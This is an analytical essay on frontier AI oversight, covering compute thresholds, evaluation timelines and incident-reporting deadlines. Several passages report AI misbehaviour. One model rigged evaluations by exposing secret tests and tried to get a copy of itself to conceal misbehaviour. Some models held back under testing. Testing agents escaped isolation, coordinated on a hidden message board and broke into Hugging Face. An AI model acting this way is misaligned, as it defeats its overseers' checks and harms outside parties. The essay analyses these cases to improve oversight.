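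Extra computation at the time of use produces the fastest of these gains, because anyone with access to the model can buy it. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the user can recognise a success, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Real attempts are not independent, and METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. Repetition would not help on those tasks, though letting the model reason for longer might. The supply of this computation is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

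The widest gap in the rules concerns distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The EU count includes the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is public, but excludes the compute used to train the parent model. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a parent far above the threshold while staying far below it. New York's original RAISE Act covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, whatever its size, but the March amendment removed that clause, as Cooley notes.

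### How large the gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, proposed comparing such gains by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from scale alone. It called this the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques it surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

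By that measure, a single fivefold gain could make a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, while barely changing its official operation count. But the gains vary between tasks, so a technique that gives a fivefold gain in mathematics may do nothing for biology. Gains from two techniques used together also may not multiply.

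Those results describe models that are now very old. More recently, the reasoning models of September 2024 began about nine months ahead of the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, largely because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. With training compute growing fivefold a year, nine months corresponds to a 3.3-fold increase in compute. This equivalence is rough because the earlier progress came from better methods as well as more compute. It also covers only the initial step, and progress since then has been more than twice as fast.

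It is harder to say how much of that later progress came after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from longer reasoning on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, but say that larger pretraining runs were still helping. If WeirdML showed no acceleration because it limits tools and attempts, some of the speed-up elsewhere depends on tools and repeated attempts, which are the two gains in the table that compute thresholds don't count.

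### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold that caught every dangerous model on the day legislators wrote it would soon miss some. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 in model fees today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

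Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model that reaches a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, while an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found anything from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability may fall more slowly.

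That second rate determines how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement falls *r*-fold each year. After log 10 / log *r* years, the requirement will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a developer could then reproduce the ability without notifying anyone. If *r* is 3, that takes about 25 months. If *r* matched Epoch's figure of 13 for prices, it would take 11 months. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate that would shorten it to under seven months, although a commenter gave several reasons to think the post's estimates are too high.

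As growing numbers of ordinary models cross the threshold, a notice that once applied to only a handful of companies becomes routine. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25. It also projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

Raising the threshold reduces the paperwork but lets models with greater abilities go unreported, and lowering it does the reverse. If legislators raised it fivefold a year to keep pace with the frontier, it would be 25 times higher after two years. If *r* is 3, an ability that originally took as much compute as the old threshold would by then need only a ninth as much, which is 1/225 of the new threshold.

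European governments have mostly argued about the paperwork. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among its plans for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though the threshold dated from 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can adopt the changes.

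### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because they want an easy way to decide which developers to examine and rely on the examination to establish how dangerous a model is. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. California's annual review must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would do poorly on the first criterion, because it can't be run until there is a model to test.

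The EU rules also let the Commission correct cases where the threshold misclassifies a model. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and obey the rules in the meantime. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. The Commission can impose the same duties on the provider of a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

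This correction is much slower for models below the threshold. Duties apply to a model above it as soon as it qualifies, but to a model below it only after somebody notices what it can do, persuades the Commission and waits for a decision. California's legislators foresaw a similar difficulty, and acknowledged in their law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be needed then.

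The defence works well for the largest developers. Regulators already know who they are and can learn from a compute notice when the next big model is coming. The size of the run can also be informative, since an EU notice must give it to two significant figures. A run five times larger than last year's largest would be on trend, while one 25 times larger would be two years of growth at once and a good reason to prepare for a jump.

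But regulators who know whom to examine still need to know when to examine them again. Counting operations would have given them little hint of the jump that reasoning models made in 2024. The second premise holds for jumps of that kind, at least for compute. California's law has a more promising trigger, because a developer must publish a new report whenever it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, however little compute the modification took. But the developer decides what counts as substantial, and the report isn't due until the day of release, which may come well after internal deployment.

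## How long it takes to find out what a model can do

Compute counts give little warning of gains made after pretraining, so evaluators have to find those gains by testing the model. The earlier hypothetical example allowed 20 days for this. Outside evaluations of real frontier models have taken from a few days to about a month, and at least one reached no conclusion. Evaluators also need tests hard enough for the newest models, and those tests take much longer to build than to run.

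### From access to result

According to METR's published description of its time-horizon evaluations, staff begin by getting access to the model and learning how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they set up controls on who can use it and fix problems with its API, the interface their software uses to send it requests. If the weights are public, they look for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because some of METR's tasks are secret.

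They then choose the agent software, or scaffold, which gives the model its tools and returns the result of each action to it. They try the options on a small set of practice tasks and look for spurious failures, which have causes unrelated to the model's ability. For example, the model might write its commands in a format that the scaffold can't read.

They run the main test only after this. The model attempts each task six times, and each attempt has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. These thousand or so runs should take about a day, but staff have to rerun some of them when the software that runs the tasks breaks down or a task turns out to be faulty.

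After the tests run, staff check whether limits on the run held the model back and whether it cheated. They find suspicious runs with keyword searches, other language models and searches by hand, and several reviewers decide how to rescore them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. More computers would shorten only the day spent running the tests, since people do most of the remaining work and each step depends on the one before.

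The public often waits longer. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 15 days after the model's release, and its result for Opus 4.5 after 25 days. It published its result for Claude Mythos Preview 31 days after Anthropic announced the model. METR also lacks the staff to test every model. As of August 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April.

### How long outside testers get

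Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and the tests it went through, with each major model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed in system cards and testers' own reports. miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The testers include government institutes in Britain and the United States, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour.

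| Model | Outside tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
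| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| *EU Code of Practice* | *Any* | *At least 20 business days for most systemic risks* |

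The entries are not strictly comparable, because some give the length of access and others the length of the work. Many developers disclose no period. For example, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for how long.

Even so, most of the periods are far shorter than the one in the last row, which comes from the code that AI companies can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Only GPT-5's period comes close. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, but spent only three weeks on the evaluation.

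Extra time lets testers design methods for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). That makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. But the developer has to assign staff to support the testers and may have to delay a release. Four weeks of testing is a lot to ask of a company like Anthropic, which released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5.

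Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which had little time to test the model. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. According to the system card, the model often remarked during early tests that it was being tested, so Apollo could learn little about its normal behaviour without new experiments. Apollo expected these to take a significant amount of time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment.

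### When the tests become too easy

A test is saturated when it is so easy that it can't distinguish between stronger models. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, which researchers replaced with harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on the new exam was 13.4% when it came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later raised it to 44.7%.

METR has had the same trouble. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update to its tests, raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became more precise, with the top of its confidence interval falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Ninety-nine days after the update, Claude Mythos Preview prompted METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours.

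The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours and a model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. A model with a 16-hour horizon should pass half of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon should pass 80%, or four out of five. But the weaker model has a 19% chance of passing at least four by luck, so the test could easily fail to distinguish the two, even though they are nearly nine months of progress apart on the trend since 2023. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much if a model tends to get the same result on a given task every time.

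Saturation also makes the results depend more on how researchers analyse them. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones.

Replacing a saturated test is slow. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, 28 weeks after the warning. In the title, they describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

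Timing how long the tasks take people is part of the difficulty. In January, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, and half of all attempts failed. It would need to hire about six experts. If each worked the full 160 hours at $100 an hour, the task would cost $96,000, and the results would take at least a month even if all six started on the same day.

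That wait grows with the time horizon. A doubling time of 131 days is about 750 working hours. If the best model's horizon starts at 16 hours and keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach 750 hours in about two years. After that, timing a single expert on a task as long as the horizon would take longer than the horizon takes to double.

Researchers can guess the times instead, or break long tasks into parts, but both add error. Even measured times can be disputed, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%.

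### When a model cheats

Longer tasks don't help measure what a model can do if the model cheats on them. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR used for grading. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

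The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress on the trend since 2023. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, is not necessarily the cautious choice. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, and the method would then understate what the model can do.

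METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence of whether a model has departed from it. The test scores are better evidence, though they came from the model's developer.

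### Why a quick result can be wrong

Even an evaluation that finishes on time can miss a dangerous ability if testers do too little to draw it out. When METR gave five models the same tasks under its old scaffold and a new one, two of them did significantly better under the old one. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old scaffold and 6 with the new one, and o3's was 94 minutes with the old and 78 with the new. The difference nearly disappeared on METR's newer set of tasks, which suggests that the best scaffold may depend on the tasks.

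Too few attempts can have the same effect. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, all six of METR's attempts will fail in about 74% of evaluations (0.95^6). But the user in the earlier example, who made 50 attempts, would very probably succeed at least once. Six attempts are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to show that a model can't do a particular dangerous task.

Testers can also underestimate a model if they have only the public version. Charnock and colleagues point out that its safeguards can hide the model's abilities, and that usage limits may prevent testers from collecting enough results. Criminals who get around the safeguards or steal the weights won't face the same obstacles.

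A result can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when tested. METR's February progress report (2026) warned that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and described better automated monitors for catching cheating and deliberate underperformance. These monitors can use the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

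That method works only while models write down what they are doing. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a lot about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI could detect these behaviours. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, and it says an ordinary evaluation before release could not determine whether they had.

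All these errors can make a model look weaker than it is. A finding that a model can carry out an attack therefore deserves more trust than a finding that it can't, provided the model didn't cheat. Release gates depend on the less trustworthy finding, because they let a model through when testers find no dangerous capability.

### Models that only the developer has used

The outside tests in the table all came shortly before a release, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal deployment. A model with harmful aims might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo adds that testing a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the July 2026 incident in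 which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The most ambitious attempt so far to examine internal models is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human's knowledge or permission.

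METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that was hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended.

The companies also kept a good deal of control, since they could redact private information and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But it published the report without needing their approval.

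METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the two assessments are nine months apart, an ability that appears at a random time between them will go an average of four and a half months before it can be assessed. That is slightly longer than the doubling time of the best time horizon.

### How testing could speed up

The simplest way to shorten these delays is to automate more of the work. If software could handle the setup, the repairs and the review of suspected cheating, METR's one to two weeks might shrink to little more than the day of running, saving 6 to 13 days at best. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff had no use for the tests that models designed, so automation would not save the months that testers spend building harder ones.

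Testing early versions of a model saves more time, because testers can work while the developer finishes the model. METR began work on GPT-5 four weeks before its release and had preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Had METR started on release day and taken just as long, it would have had those results 22 days after the release.

Testing an early version of a model saves time, but that version may lack abilities that the finished model has. A short second round of tests on the final version would reduce the risk of missing them, though it would use up some of the time saved.

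Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, could save the most time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic has already used such a power to remove most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment of AI research at the company.

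OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal deployment. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team's access has a defined scope, but the team may tell the public about the limits of that access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

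OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

Evaluators already on site at an AI developer don't have to wait for the next release or industry-wide assessment. If they can see new models as they appear, they could cut the average wait from four and a half months to days. They could also skip much of the work of setting up access.

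They would still need tests hard enough for the models, and they can save time only while they are there and only on the questions they are allowed to study. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots are mainly about whether models deceive people or resist control, so a sudden improvement in a model's ability to design a pathogen, for example, would fall outside both.

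## Monitoring models in use and reporting incidents

Evaluators can only find the abilities they think to test for. Once a model is in use, many people give it tasks that no evaluator would have thought of. A company that monitors this use can, in principle, learn of a new ability on the day somebody first uses it, rather than waiting for the next measurement. But somebody has to use the ability before the company can see it, and that first use may already do harm.

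### What a company can see

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can record every conversation. If the model works as an agent, the company can also record each command and its result. No staff could read all this, so companies rely on classifiers, which are programs that score each exchange for signs of misuse. If the score is high, the system may block the answer or send the exchange to a human reviewer.

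A flag mostly shows what the user wanted. A request for help breaking into a bank looks much the same whether the model is bad or very good at hacking. To learn whether the model has a new ability, reviewers have to find out whether the attempt worked. Agent records are the best source because they include the outcome. If agents failed at some type of attack throughout March and succeed in April, the records will show the change. A conversation about making a poison is less informative because the user tries the recipe somewhere the company can't see.

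Companies also investigate misuse. Analysts start from a suspicious account, look for others connected to it, and work out what the user and the model each did. An investigation can reveal a capability in more detail than a test, including how much help the model still needed from people, but it can't begin until somebody has tried to misuse the model.

Other evidence comes from outside the company. The EU's Code of Practice suggests collecting it through sources such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), and searches of software repositories, known malware and social media. Companies that sign the Code must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*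 (2025) explains.

Some of these sources can reveal an ability before it does any damage. Enthusiasts often post what a new model can do within hours of its release. The Code also generally requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days, or six weeks.

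Police reports, news stories and incident databases mostly reveal harm. The AI Incident Database draws largely on press coverage, so a case usually appears there only after something has gone wrong, someone has linked it to AI and a journalist has reported it. Victims may find it hard to tell that AI was involved. After Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, it took the company and OpenAI four days to compare evidence and realise that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

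### When the clock starts

A company that discovers a serious incident may have to report it to a government. The EU's AI Act requires reports without undue delay, and the Code of Practice specifies the deadline in days. California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, sets two deadlines, and New York's RAISE Act will add another when it takes effect in January. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain its decisions to keep developing and using them.

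| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
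| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers that risk |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Risks of all its public models and some internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months | The calendar |
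| Anthropic's separate analysis | An internal model with significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | 30 days | Anthropic determines that it has such a model |

All the incident deadlines start when the developer knows something, so an incident that nobody has noticed doesn't start one. The Code's deadline also starts when a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company in New York can't postpone the report until it has finished deciding what happened, because the 72 hours also run from the moment it has grounds for a reasonable belief that there has been an incident.

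A short deadline therefore does nothing about slow detection. The time from an incident to the government's hearing of it is at most

detection delay + reporting deadline.

Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an incident. It must then report the incident to the government by day 75 under California's 15-day rule, or by day 63 under New York's three-day rule. Switching from California's deadline to New York's would save at most 12 days, whereas noticing the incident in half the time would save 30.

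Reporting deadlines like these may discourage companies from looking hard for incidents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a similar problem with earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, which required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model reached higher levels of capability. This gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. Reporting an incident is far less of a burden than pausing development, but it can bring bad publicity and lawsuits, and a company that never investigates has less to report.

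The definition of an incident also matters. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government watch for dangerous new capabilities. Near misses are more useful for that purpose than disasters, because they reveal a capability before it has done serious damage. California's definition mostly covers actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

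The Code puts more emphasis on near misses but doesn't require companies to include them in the initial report. That report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Companies can add information about related near misses in updates, which are due at least every four weeks, or in the final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

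### Reports that follow the calendar

Some reports are due whether or not anybody has noticed an incident. California requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. As of January, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). New York also requires quarterly summaries unless the state agrees to another reasonable schedule (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Only officials who need to know can see California's summaries, so other developers may never learn from them.

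Anthropic's Risk Reports are public, apart from redactions. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a new model the day after that date, the first scheduled report to cover it may come out seven months later, because the current report can take up to a month to be published and the following one up to six more.

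The 30-day rule is meant to shorten that gap, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement. The 30 days start only when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The scheduled reports depend on the same judgement, since they have to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has made that determination by the time of publication.

The rule for internal models also covers only the risk that a model with harmful aims will sabotage important work and the risk that AI will greatly accelerate research. A sudden gain in an internal model's ability to hack or to design a pathogen would not start the 30-day clock unless Anthropic thought it raised one of those risks. This limit makes some sense, because a company's own staff are less likely than strangers to misuse a model. But it would be a poor rule for a model that somebody stole, or one that attacked other companies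 without being told to.

Williams and Freund point out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself. The policy requires outside review only if a model crosses a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. But they think the reports are a real improvement, since no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

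### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that reporting deadlines can do little when an incident begins long before anyone reports it. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly one that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for each other on an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their tests.

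The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, and from press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the message board began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help | 0 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 14 |
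| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the affected service offline, which also clears the board | 54 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about a security incident | 65 |
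| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were involved | 70 |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at a security conference | 85 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 106 |

The starting date is uncertain by a few days, which makes little difference to what follows. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), relying on an account of the conference talk, traces the origins of the breach to 7 May. OpenAI's technical report describes a failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May and the first request for help on 12 May.

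How long the company took to detect the message board depends on whose knowledge counts. One team noticed it after two weeks. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June, fourteen days before the break-in, also knew about the board and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. But the leaders responsible for handling the July outage didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated a sign that agents were cooperating against the rules as an ordinary security problem, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests.

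OpenAI detected the behaviour well before the harm, and most of the delay came after detection. The finding did not reach the people who could have understood and acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

This makes the legal deadlines harder to apply, because they assume that a company learns of an incident all at once. If the discovery of 5 July had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the break-in. New York's 72-hour rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 8 July. California's 15-day limit would have allowed until 20 July. Even a report on 8 July would have left a regulator only three days before the break-in to understand the problem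 and persuade OpenAI to stop.

It is unclear whether any of these rules covered what OpenAI knew on 5 July. Nobody had been hurt, and as far as the responders knew, the agents had attacked only the company's own systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. Andrš, however, warns that the AI Act may bind companies even for models they never put on sale. Regulators would do well to settle whether the rules cover unreleased models before the next incident.

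OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public a day later, well within the Code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. But by the time OpenAI understood, nine days had passed since the agents broke in, and Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by itself.

The independent account took longer and covered less. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published 36 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its role. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the eight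 weeks in which OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack, so the public has to rely mostly on the company's own account of those weeks.

Publicity can still help with the next incident. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. It is unclear whether they looked harder because of OpenAI's disclosure, but a regulator who heard about one such case would have an obvious reason to ask every other developer to check.

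### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic dealt more quickly with an espionage campaign that it detected in mid-September 2025. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how large the operation was, closed accounts as it found them, notified targeted organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November.

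At OpenAI, by comparison, staff repaired the affected service in early July, but the agents soon got around the repairs. The company didn't begin shutting down the evaluation until 19 July, 22 days after the June alert and 54 days after the sighting in late May. Part of the explanation is probably that Anthropic faced a familiar problem. Outsiders were misusing a product through accounts, and the company had staff whose job was to look for that. At OpenAI, the suspicious activity came from the company's own hacking evaluation, which was supposed to produce unusual behaviour.

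Anthropic was slower to tell the public, though, disclosing the campaign about two months after detecting it, while OpenAI made its announcement two days after its alert of 19 July. Anthropic acted fast once it detected the campaign, but its announcement didn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers worked before Anthropic noticed.

The attackers had also broken into a small number of their targets, and for those organisations the response came after the harm. Closing the accounts may have prevented break-ins at the rest, although nobody can know how many attempts would have succeeded.

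The investigation revealed a capability as well as harm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A test can suggest that a model is able to do most of the work in a real operation, and records of an actual campaign are more convincing, but those records exist only after someone has run the campaign.

### Why frequent misuse is easier to catch

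Monitoring works best when misuse is common and the same people repeat it. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers will get about 10,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 conversations a day are dangerous, the classifier will catch 900 of them, and about one in twelve flagged conversations will be dangerous. If only one a day is dangerous, reviewers will have to read about 11,000 flagged conversations for each dangerous one they find.

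Repeated misuse is also easier to detect. At that rate, an innocent user who has 20 conversations has only a 0.2% chance of triggering a false alarm, so an account with several flags in a day deserves a close look. A classifier that is fairly unreliable on single conversations can therefore still expose a gang that uses the service for fraud every day.

A careful attacker might disguise requests well enough to reduce each one's chance of being flagged to 20%. The classifier would then miss an average of four uses before catching one. Those four uses take less than half a day if the attacker uses the model ten times a day, but four months at one use a month. If a single use is enough to do the harm, the attacker has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the average delay is probably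 longer.

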